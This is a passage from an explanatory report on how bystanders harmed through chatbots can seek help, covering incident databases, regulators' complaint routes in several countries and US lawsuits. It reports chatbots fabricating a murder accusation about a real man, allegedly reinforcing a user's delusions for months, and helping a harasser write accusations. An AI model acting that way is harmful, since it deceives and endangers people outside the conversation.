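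These biases multiply. Suppose that fake videos of celebrities pass the six filters at rates of 95%, 90%, 95%, 80%, 90% and 95%. About 56% of them would reach the database, so 20 entries would represent only 36 celebrities. The 10,000 harassed private people would also have 20 entries, so the two problems would look the same size to anyone comparing the totals.

A real comparison suggests the gap can be even larger. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 records from 2025 that matched their question about suicide and self-harm, six of them about individual people. They estimated that about 4 million conversations in the United States that year fitted the same description. The estimate is rough because they applied OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, and many of those conversations probably led to no injury. Still, we clearly can't use the databases to measure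 how common such harm is.

Incident databases also can't show whether chatbots are becoming safer. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that these harmful conversations increased about 1.7 times between 2024 and 2025, while conversations in which people sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm roughly tripled. By these estimates, the risk per conversation fell even though the total harm grew. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and company data to track sexual deepfakes, which are now common enough to measure directly.

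### Who sends in the reports?

Anyone can contribute to the AI Incident Database, but a few people have supplied most of its incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that seven submitters accounted for 462 of the 657 incidents in the database on 5 May 2024, or just over 70%.

That figure needs care because one of the seven "submitters" is "Anonymous", a label that could cover dozens of people, and another is AIAAIC. The other five are named individuals, who together supplied about 52%. The largest contributor, Daniel Atherton, submitted 149 incidents. He also edits records and co-wrote the current editorial guide.

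By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Mengesha and colleagues describe correspondence with some contributors, most of whom submit articles they happen to read. Some anonymous contributors may be victims, but a typical submission seems to come from someone who follows AI news.

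A few experienced contributors probably make the records more consistent, but coverage then depends on what those people read. Agarwal and Nene found that the largest sources were American and British outlets, led by the Guardian. Contributors could easily miss a victim whose story appears only in a local paper in another language.

### The risk of exposing a victim again

A database entry can make a painful episode easier to find, because the database is designed to keep it searchable for years, while news coverage may soon fade.

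Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe victims by group first and to leave out names that add nothing to the account. For example, the AI Incident Database lists the women in the Pittsburgh case as *Stalking victims*. Editors may name someone who is central to an event or has chosen a public role, such as plaintiff. One record in the database names a man who is suing OpenAI and lists "People with bipolar disorder" among those harmed. He had made his case public, but he may not have expected a permanent index entry linking his name to his diagnosis.

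A victim's name may remain in the database even if editors leave it out of the summary, because they also store the full text of each source. They do this to preserve the evidence in case the original page disappears. If a newspaper named a victim and later agreed to remove her name, the stored copy might still include it.

The person who submits a report has some protection. According to the AI Incident Database's privacy policy, people can submit as "Anonymous", but those who give a name appear on a public leaderboard, so a victim is better off leaving hers out. AIAAIC requires her name, so she has to rely on its promise of confidentiality.

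It is less clear how she could get an existing record changed. The same privacy policy gives people covered by EU data protection law the right to request correction or deletion of their data, and Californians the right to request deletion, both with exceptions. But the policy mostly concerns data about visitors and contributors, so it may not help someone named in a stored article. Atherton and McGregor say that editors may reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. They don't describe a procedure for a victim who accepts that a record is accurate but wants it taken down, and neither does the OECD's methodology page. Anyone unhappy with an AIAAIC entry can send a complaint.

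Naming the harasser is legally risky because, in England and the United States, a person can generally sue anyone who repeats a defamatory accusation about them, and adding "allegedly" is not a complete defence. Fair and accurate reports of court proceedings usually have some protection, so a lawsuit is a safer source than a victim's own post. The AI Incident Database does name some accused people. Its page about OpenAI, for example, includes a summary of the Florida State shooting with the suspect's name and the fact that he has pleaded not guilty. Doe's lawyers avoided the problem by calling her former boyfriend "the user".

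### The case for keeping these records

A published incident record lets other people see that a victim's case is not unique, whereas her report to OpenAI stays private. This especially helps bystanders, who rarely have a way to find each other. A lawyer preparing a case like Doe's could use the Pittsburgh record to find another stalker who had relied on ChatGPT for encouragement.

Researchers use the records to look for patterns. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* sorts incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the OECD's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. The earlier comparison of incidents with companies' securities filings also required a public list.

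Governments could use this evidence too. The OECD built its monitor partly to inform regulation, and mandatory reports to governments are still too narrow to replace news coverage.

McGregor has also argued that a public list puts pressure on companies. He told The Next Web (2021) that once someone has collected and shared the bad outcomes, companies can no longer claim ignorance. The argument is reasonable, and could help a victim who had to prove in court that a developer knew about a danger. But it works only if companies read the list. The AI Incident Database names product developers and public relations managers among its users, but gives no indication of how many there are or what they do with the records.

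### Has an entry ever led to a repair?

There seems to be no documented case of a developer changing a model or banning a user because of a database entry. Many records describe repairs, but these had other causes.

The clearest example involving a bystander is the actor Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI. In 2024 OpenAI released a voice assistant that sounded like her, after she had refused to license her voice. OpenAI suspended the voice but insisted that it belonged to another actor. Johansson got the kind of result that most bystanders want before the database recorded the dispute, but she was famous and had begun seeking legal action.

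The Tumbler Ridge case is similar. The AI Incident Database stores the letter in which O'Leary set out the changes OpenAI promised. She attributed them to what the company had learned after the shooting and to a meeting with Canadian ministers that week, and didn't mention the database.

Records can also list a "response" when the developer has done nothing. Atherton and McGregor now use the word for any concrete action anyone takes because of an incident, including a prosecution, not just a company statement. In the Pittsburgh record, the response is the Justice Department's announcement of the guilty plea. Counting responses under the new definition would show little about whether developers fix anything.

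A developer might have quietly fixed a fault after reading an entry, and outsiders couldn't tell. The database's editors could test fairly easily whether notifying developers leads to fixes. They could notify developers about a random half of the new records that describe a repeatable fault, then check three months later whether more of the faults had disappeared in that half than in the other. Even if the notices worked, they would mainly lead to model fixes. A woman being stalked would still need someone to look for her stalker's account, which the editors can't access.

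## Which public authorities take complaints from non-users?

Unlike database editors, public authorities can make a company answer questions, fine it and sometimes order it to delete material. Most of them accept complaints from people who have never used the chatbot in question. But they usually treat a complaint as information about the company, and they don't have to help the person who sent it.

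Australia's online safety regulator is the clearest exception, because it can order the removal of material that targets one person. Data-protection authorities in the EU and the UK can order a company to correct or erase someone's data, and must at least tell complainants what happened to their complaints.

| Authority and law | Who may complain? | About what? | Must it answer? | Can it order help for that person? | In force since |
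|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office, AI Act | Anyone who gives a name | Breaches of the AI Act by the main chatbot makers | Reference number, and a reply if the complaint is outside its remit | No, only compliance by the company | August 2026 |
| EU: national coordinators, Digital Services Act | Users and organisations acting for them | Breaches of that Act | Information on the complaint's status | Rarely, it can order a company to end a breach | February 2024 |
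| EU: data-protection authorities, GDPR | Anyone whose data a company handles | Misuse of that data | Progress or outcome within three months | Yes, correction or erasure | May 2018 |
| UK: Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Anyone | Failures by online services | No | No | March 2025 (illegal content) |
| UK: Information Commissioner, data-protection law | Anyone whose data a company handles | Misuse of that data | Yes, the outcome | Yes, correction or erasure | May 2018 |
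| Australia: eSafety, Online Safety Act | Residents, or someone acting for them | Serious abuse and intimate images | No fixed deadline | Yes, removal within 24 hours | January 2022 |
| US: FTC and state attorneys general | Anyone | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Generally no | Rarely | Varies |
| California: Office of Emergency Services, SB 53 | Anyone | "Critical safety incidents" | No | No | January 2026 |
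| China: internet regulators, generative AI rules | Users | Services that break the rules | No deadline in the rules | It can order the company to correct a breach | August 2023 |
| India: Grievance Appellate Committees, IT Rules | Anyone unhappy with a company's decision | Content on online services | Aims to decide in 30 days | Yes | 2023 |
| South Korea: science ministry, AI Basic Act | Anyone | Certain breaches of the Act | No deadline in the Act | It can order the company to correct a breach | January 2026 |

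Several governments also require companies to report serious incidents, but those rules don't give the person harmed a right to be heard or to learn that a report exists.

### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. Authorities must take these complaints "into account" in their supervision, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, but they don't have to investigate or rule on every complaint.

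This right took effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the EU had changed who supervises the best-known chatbots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the only supervisor for most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT falls into both categories. A national authority would normally be responsible for another company's app built on an OpenAI model, so a victim who doesn't know which product the harasser used can't be sure where to complain.

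The AI Office takes complaints through a web form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. Complainants give their name, contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description. They get a reference number, and the AI Office will tell them if the complaint falls outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to another authority. It doesn't promise to tell them the result of an accepted complaint.

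Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that affected individuals can use the form without any professional link to the company. But they can't use it anonymously. A stalking victim, for example, has to give her name, though she can probably leave out the stalker's, because the AI Office supervises companies and not their private users. The AI Office has a separate anonymous channel for people who work with AI providers, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

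The AI Office can order a company to explain its system and to keep relevant data and documents, which might stop the company from deleting evidence about its safeguards. However, the AI Office can use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so a victim is unlikely to get the chat logs this way. When a national regulator asks the AI Office to act, it must say within four months whether it will, but the regulation sets no deadline for answering individuals.

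#### Finding a breach to complain about

A complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, and harassment by text may not involve one. The Act's duties on deployers don't apply to someone using a chatbot privately, and the Act doesn't plainly prohibit companies from offering a chatbot that can write a cruel letter. Two rules with a deadline of 2 December 2026 may still help some victims.

The European Union has a new ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Companies can't offer a system designed for this, or a general-purpose tool that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to "correct observed or reported misuse". So if several women told a company that people were using its tool to make nude images of them, and the company changed nothing, their reports would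 be evidence that it had broken the law. The EU lists notice and action systems (for receiving and acting on reports) among the possible safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban doesn't cover text, or pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden.

The other rule requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. A reliable mark would help a bystander show that AI was involved, and she could complain if a company's chatbot didn't add one. But text may lose its mark when someone copies it into a PDF, so a missing mark wouldn't prove that the company had broken the rule.

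The AI Act also gives an "affected person" a right to an explanation, but only when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make an important decision about them. A rejected job applicant might qualify. The woman with the fake psychological report would qualify only if her employer had used such a system to decide what to do about her.

### Can a non-user complain under the Digital Services Act?

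Under the Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, but Article 53 gives the right to complain to a regulator only to "recipients of the service", meaning people who use the service, and to organisations acting for them. They complain to the digital services coordinator in their own country, which can forward the complaint to the country where the company is based. Both sides have a right to be heard and to be told the complaint's status.

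A woman who opens a shared ChatGPT link to read what ChatGPT wrote about her has arguably used the service. If she has only received a PDF by email, she probably hasn't. Her case is harder because another article expressly gives people who have submitted a notice the right to use a platform's internal complaint system, while Article 53 doesn't mention them. A company's lawyers could argue that legislators left them out on purpose.

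If the coordinator accepts her complaint, it will look at whether the company has broken the Act, for example by failing to provide a working notice system. It won't normally decide whether the company should have banned a particular user.

### Data protection and the Holmen case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives non-users in the EU their clearest right to complain. It protects anyone whose personal data an organisation handles, whether or not they are a customer. They can complain to the data protection authority where they live or work, which must inform them of the progress or outcome within three months. The authority can order a company to correct or erase data, but the EU's highest court has ruled that authorities need not use these powers every time they find a breach.

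Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, tried this route after asking ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he was serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons and trying to kill a third, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). The privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf, not a lawsuit as that headline suggests, with Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, on 20 March. It argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate, and asked Datatilsynet to order the company to delete the false output and adjust its model.

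Datatilsynet confirmed receipt the same day. Ireland's Data Protection Commission then took over, because when a company handles data across borders, the authority in the country of its main European base normally leads the case, and OpenAI had set up an Irish company in 2024. On 24 November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb's case log still listed the case as pending. The last event in the log was an update from the Irish authority on 30 June 2025.

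Holmen has had no ruling, but ChatGPT stopped producing the false story, though not because of an order. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports noyb's explanation that ChatGPT had begun searching the internet for its answers. In an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the data and could only block certain prompts. If the same is true in Holmen's case, the underlying model could still produce the false story even if ChatGPT now gives the right answer.

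The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes failed attempts to get the same story from ChatGPT and four other chatbots. These failures don't show that ChatGPT never produced the story, but the reporters didn't have the complete chat history, so they couldn't rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts had influenced the answer. The privacy group says that ChatGPT's memory was off and that other accounts could produce the story, but it hasn't published proof of the second claim.

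Holmen found the falsehood while using ChatGPT himself, but his right to complain didn't depend on being a user. If a woman's neighbour showed her a similar answer about herself, she could bring the same complaint. She would need a copy of the neighbour's conversation, or would have to get ChatGPT to repeat the claim.

She might also wait a long time for a decision, because the three-month rule guarantees only news about her complaint. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, one European authority issued an early decision on the period around ChatGPT's launch, but no other published a final enforcement decision about ChatGPT. The Forum suggests that the move to Ireland may have stalled pending cases.

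For the woman with the PDF, the GDPR's right of access may be more useful than its accuracy requirement. If her former partner's ChatGPT history contains her name and his accusations, OpenAI is storing personal data about her. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities by private individuals, but not the companies that provide the tools for them. She could ask OpenAI for a copy of her data and for its erasure, but she should ask for the copy first, since she may need the chats as evidence. OpenAI would normally have a month to reply. It could object that it can't find her in its records or that the chats also contain his private information. If it refused, she could complain to the data-protection authority.

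### The UK: rights against the company, not a ruling from Ofcom

The UK's Online Safety Act explicitly provides for bystanders, which many of the companies' forms do not. It defines an "affected person" as someone in the UK who doesn't use a service but has a particular connection to it, such as being the subject of its content. Services under the Act must let both users and affected persons report illegal content and complain that the company is failing in certain duties. The "UK user" wording on OpenAI's form therefore appears narrower than the Act requires.

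Ofcom, which enforces the Act, uses individual complaints to decide which companies to investigate, but doesn't settle them. Since the end of 2025, eligible organisations have also been able to bring "super-complaints" about widespread harm, and Ofcom must respond to them. A charity that had collected similar cases from many stalking victims might therefore get a response that the victims couldn't get individually.

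The Act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share material with each other. It therefore covers a chatbot that searches the web or lets people publish characters, but may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot. Because of this limit, Ofcom's Grok investigation covered images on X but not those made in the separate Grok app. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. Even if the Act covered every chatbot, a victim would depend on the company to handle her report and on Ofcom to notice if the company routinely failed to handle such reports.

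The Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, can do more for an individual complainant. The Commissioner must tell complainants the outcome, and a tribunal can step in if they hear nothing for three months. But complainants aren't entitled to a full investigation. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner can close a complaint without deciding whether the organisation broke the law.

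Since 19 June 2026, organisations that handle people's data have also had to accept complaints directly from those people, acknowledge each one within 30 days and report the outcome without undue delay. This may be the most useful rule for a British bystander, because it covers everyone whose data a company handles. She could frame an abuse notice partly as a data complaint and be entitled to a reply about her data, but the company wouldn't have to tell her whether it had banned the user she reported.

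### Australia: a regulator that can order removal

Australia's eSafety Commissioner handles complaints from individuals. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, an Australian resident can report an intimate image shared without consent, including a fake one, without contacting the platform first. The Commissioner can order the platform, the hosting company or the person who posted the image to remove it within 24 hours, and can direct that person to take steps to prevent a repeat.

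The rules for abusive text are stricter. An adult must first complain to the service and wait 48 hours. The material must be menacing, harassing or offensive, and an ordinary reasonable person must conclude that its author probably intended to cause serious physical or psychological harm. Damage to someone's reputation isn't enough by itself.

An Australian in the position of the woman with the PDF would have a better chance under this scheme than under the other laws, because it can cover email. She would need to show that her former partner was trying to cause her serious psychological harm, not just to embarrass her at work. His other messages might prove it. The Commissioner could then order him to remove material he controlled, but that wouldn't necessarily delete the copies in her employer's inbox or automatically close his chatbot account.

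The Commissioner received 9,060 reports of image-based abuse in the year to June 2023, up from 4,169 the year before. Sexual extortion accounted for much of the increase, so we can't tell from these figures how many people complained about AI-generated images.

The Commissioner can also take people who ignore the rules to court. In September 2025, the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake images of Australian women. The case began in 2023, so the penalty took much longer than a 24-hour removal order, and the money went to the government rather than the women.

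### The United States: complaints as evidence

The Federal Trade Commission takes reports from anyone but tells people it can't resolve individual cases. It shares the reports with other law enforcement agencies and uses them to find patterns. Apart from the takedown rules for intimate images, no federal scheme decides individual complaints from non-users about chatbots.

State attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them under consumer protection law. Some offices forward complaints to the company or offer informal mediation, but attorneys general represent the state, not the person complaining. EPIC, a privacy group, has published a guide with former federal enforcers on how regulators can apply existing laws against unfair or deceptive practices to chatbots, but it concentrates on children who use them. A stalking victim who has bought nothing and read none of the company's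 promises isn't the usual deceived consumer, though a regulator could argue that releasing a product that foreseeably injures other people is unfair.

A regulator may be able to reach a company more easily than the victim did. Anthropic's *Point of Contact for Authorities and Regulators* lists an email address reserved for government authorities and directs everyone else to the company's content-reporting routes. A victim who has a case number from the company can reasonably include it in a complaint to her attorney general, so that officials can ask about a specific report.

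### China, India and South Korea

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to set up a convenient way for the public to complain. Providers must publish their procedure and time limits, handle complaints promptly and report the result. The rules give only users a separate right to complain to the authorities, so a bystander has a weaker claim to an answer from the regulator than from the company.

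The Chinese rules also require providers to warn or restrict people who use the service for illegal activity, or suspend or end their service, and then report them to the authorities. This duty comes closer than those in Europe or California to what a stalking victim wants, because one user's conduct can trigger it. It also gives an authoritarian government reports about users whose only offence may be political speech.

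India's rules for online intermediaries give rights to "a user or a victim". Companies must appoint a grievance officer, who acknowledges complaints within 24 hours. Amendments in force since 20 February 2026 cut the normal time for resolving a complaint from 15 days to seven. They also cut the time for acting on intimate images or impersonation, including altered pictures, from 24 hours to two hours. Anyone unhappy with the officer's decision can appeal within 30 days to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee, whose orders the company must follow.

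As written, this is one of the strongest systems for an individual. The main uncertainty is whether a chatbot writing text in a private conversation counts as an intermediary, a term designed for companies that carry other people's material. The two-hour limit also leaves little time to check whether a complaint is genuine.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, defines an "affected person" as someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights are significantly affected by an AI product or service. This could include a bystander, but the main right the Act gives affected people is to an explanation of the criteria and principles behind an AI system's result, as far as that is technically and reasonably possible. An explanation might help someone who was refused a loan by an AI system, but it wouldn't stop a person from using AI to generate more accusations about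 a former partner.

The science ministry may investigate certain breaches after a complaint and can order a company to correct them. The Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision.

### What companies must report to governments

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. They usually have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified. The article does not require anyone to ask victims for their account or tell them the findings.

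Serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident, and so can a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the link between the system and the harm can also be indirect. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the example of an AI system that produces an incorrect medical analysis, where the patient is harmed only after a later clinical decision. The harm is similarly indirect when a false report causes an employer to dismiss someone. But a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't usually cover it.

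Companies will probably have little to report under Article 73 until the rules that determine which AI systems are high-risk take effect. Article 73 formally applies from August 2026, the start date given in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). However, the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

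#### A channel for "third parties"

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. They can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must let users and third parties report incidents through clear channels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then report serious incidents to the authorities within two to 15 days, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

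A bystander is a third party, so this commitment could give her a way to report harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines a resolved incident as one where the company has taken measures to "rectify the harm, if possible". But the Code mainly covers *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. It mentions intimate images made without consent as an example of harmful content to consider, though that doesn't mean a company must report every such image.

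She would also struggle to enforce the commitment if a signatory ignored her report. The duty to report incidents comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, and the AI Office's public form excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. A separate channel accepts them, but only from companies that build products on someone else's model.

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can report these incidents confidentially through the same portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. However, the law's definition of a critical safety incident excludes nearly all cases in which someone is harmed by another person's use of AI.

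*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that a *catastrophic risk* under the law involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* refers to "fifty deaths", but serious injuries count too. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The table compares Jane Doe's allegations with the four kinds of critical safety incident.

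| What counts under SB 53 | Doe's allegations |
|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | One main victim, and a man directing the chatbot |
| Theft of or tampering with the model's weights (its learned numerical settings) that causes death or injury | He used an ordinary account |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | ChatGPT did what he asked |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Nothing of the kind alleged |

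Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, with about 33 people killed or injured, would fall short, and the attacker carried it out herself.

If a developer finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police, within 24 hours. But the rule applies only to incidents that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it wouldn't have required OpenAI to warn anyone about Doe's former boyfriend.

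California's Office of Emergency Services also treats the two kinds of reporter differently: it "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. From 1 January 2027 it must send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A report from the public that officials choose not to review may therefore be left out. Outsiders can't get the companies' reports through public records requests, and the versions that legislators receive may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

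New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Its threshold for reporting is similarly high, so a stalking victim in New York would still have to rely on the police, the state attorney general or the company's own abuse team.

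## Can the courts make a company act?

Bystanders can get money or a stalker's chat logs through a court, but not through a reporting form. After months of silence from OpenAI, Doe sued and won an order for the logs four days later. But no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company owes a duty to a stranger harmed by one of its users, and most victims couldn't afford the lawsuit needed to settle the question.

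### What a lawsuit can deliver

A judge can order a company to keep an account closed or preserve evidence, and can punish it for disobeying. In an emergency, the judge may issue the order within days. Both sides must also hand over relevant evidence before trial, a process called *discovery*, so a victim who sues can demand the chats and the company's internal records about them.

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that they be released on 8 December, except for the parts about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but Corley found the company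 hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, a victim might find it easier to get a stalker's chats than his emails, because email providers have long used the Act to refuse subpoenas in civil cases. But Corley was deciding only whether to keep court documents secret, and other judges don't have to agree with her.

A victim can also get the logs without suing the AI company. The woman whose former partner emailed the fake psychological report could sue him for defamation and demand his chats in discovery. If she lived in California, she could ask for a restraining order against him, and she would pay no filing fee in a stalking case. This would cost far less than suing OpenAI, and he would be in court to answer her claims.

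#### Costs and delays

Victims in the United States often hire lawyers who take a share of any compensation, commonly about a third, and nothing if they lose. Suppose the woman lost $40,000 in work because of the report and had a 25% chance of winning. Her lawyer could expect to earn about $3,300:

$40,000 × 0.25 ÷ 3 ≈ $3,300

That might not pay for drafting the complaint. With the same odds, a $10 million claim over a death would bring the lawyer about $830,000. This helps explain why most third-party suits against chatbot companies involve killings.

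Companies can also spend months arguing about where to hold the trial. OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, saying British Columbia was the better place for them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account was in California. They also argued that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families might recover little more than funeral costs (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

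### Does a company owe a duty to a stranger?

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure harmed her. She doesn't have to be a customer, just as a pedestrian doesn't need a contract with a driver to sue him. Her claim is harder to win because another person attacked or harassed her. American courts don't usually require a company to protect a stranger from someone else unless the company helped create the danger or had a special relationship with either person.

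Victims' lawyers therefore argue that the chatbot made the user more dangerous. They can cite *Weirum v. RKO General*, a 1975 California case about a radio station that offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, although the driver had no part in the contest. An AI company could reply that the station encouraged the race, whereas its chatbot only answered questions. That reply is less convincing if the chatbot confirmed a user's delusions about his mother for months.

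*Foreseeability* means that a reasonable company would have anticipated this kind of harm, though not necessarily the date or the weapon. California judges consider the general kind of harm when they decide whether a duty exists, and a jury then considers what the company should have realised in the particular case. This can be hard to judge even from the full logs. Daily Pioneer reported that James Gates's wife allegedly told ChatGPT she was asking about a poisonous plant to protect herself, because her husband might feed it to her. A reviewer could have concluded that she was the one in danger.

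A report made before the harm can show that the company knew about a particular threat. After Doe's notice, OpenAI could hardly claim it had no warning that the man was harassing her. It might argue that the safety team never saw the message, but the support desk had answered her, and what employees learn in their jobs usually counts as the company's knowledge. In *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, one lawyer told Twomey that a decision made by a person "with full information" is significantly harder to defend.

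But a company can know about a danger without having a legal duty to prevent it. Someone who hears that a stranger plans to attack his neighbour generally has no legal duty to warn her. Doe still has to persuade a court that OpenAI's role gave it such a duty.

#### The Tarasoff analogy

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

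In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that when therapists realise, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the potential victim or calling the police. California's legislature later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

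Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. McIntyre quotes OpenAI's answer that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That is true, but it doesn't settle the question, because *Tarasoff* depended on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and California's courts have since recognised other special relationships, such as between a university and its students. A judge could extend the duty to a company that reads a user's threats and can cut off his access.

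There are also good reasons not to extend it. A therapist has met the patient and has training in assessing danger, while OpenAI's reviewers see only text from a few of its hundreds of millions of users. As the earlier example of 10,000 reports suggested, even accurate reviewers may send the police to many harmless people.

The narrowed rule would also leave out some of the people now suing. OpenAI's staff saw descriptions of gun violence in the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, but published reports of that review don't mention an identifiable target. Doe's notice identified a victim but contained no threat of violence. The rule fits the case of the Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend much better, and OpenAI did report him.

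### Three defences

#### A chatbot is not a product

Under *product liability* law, a manufacturer can be responsible for a dangerously defective product even if it wasn't careless. This could help bystanders. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed a driver hit by someone else's defective car to sue the car's manufacturer. The court reasoned that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a car before choosing it.

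AI companies argue that a chatbot provides words, and courts don't usually treat words as products. In 1991, two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom guide lost their claim against its publisher in a federal appeals court. Victims' lawyers reply that they are challenging the design of the software, such as its tendency to agree with users. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, the victims' lawyers describe ChatGPT as a consumer product with safety defects, not a passive platform, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*. The distinction between design and words seems reasonable when a chatbot encourages someone for months, but is harder to maintain when someone asks it one factual question.

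Lawyers often add a claim that the company failed to warn users about the product's dangers. That claim makes more sense for a user who harms himself than for a bystander, since a warning on Soelberg's screen might not have protected his mother. Law Commentary also lists negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person known to be unfit to have it. A bystander's earlier report would be particularly useful evidence for that claim.

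#### Section 230

Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have applied it even when a company ignored repeated reports. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man's former boyfriend used fake profiles on a dating app to send more than 1,000 strangers to the man's home and workplace. The man said he and others had reported the profiles about 100 times, but an appeals court held that Section 230 blocked most of his claims and upheld the dismissal of the rest.

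Chatbots are different because they write their own answers. Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for information it helped create, and the law's two original sponsors have said it doesn't cover generative AI. A company could still argue that the user supplied the harmful part. For the fake psychological report, that argument would be stronger if the former partner typed in every accusation and ChatGPT only improved the wording, and much weaker if ChatGPT invented the honesty score.

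Some duties may fall outside Section 230. In 2016 a federal appeals court let a woman sue the company that owned a modelling website for not warning her that two men were using the site to find women to rape. The company allegedly knew about the men from an outside source. The court reasoned that the company could have warned her without removing anything from the site, but didn't decide whether the company had a duty to warn her.

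#### The First Amendment

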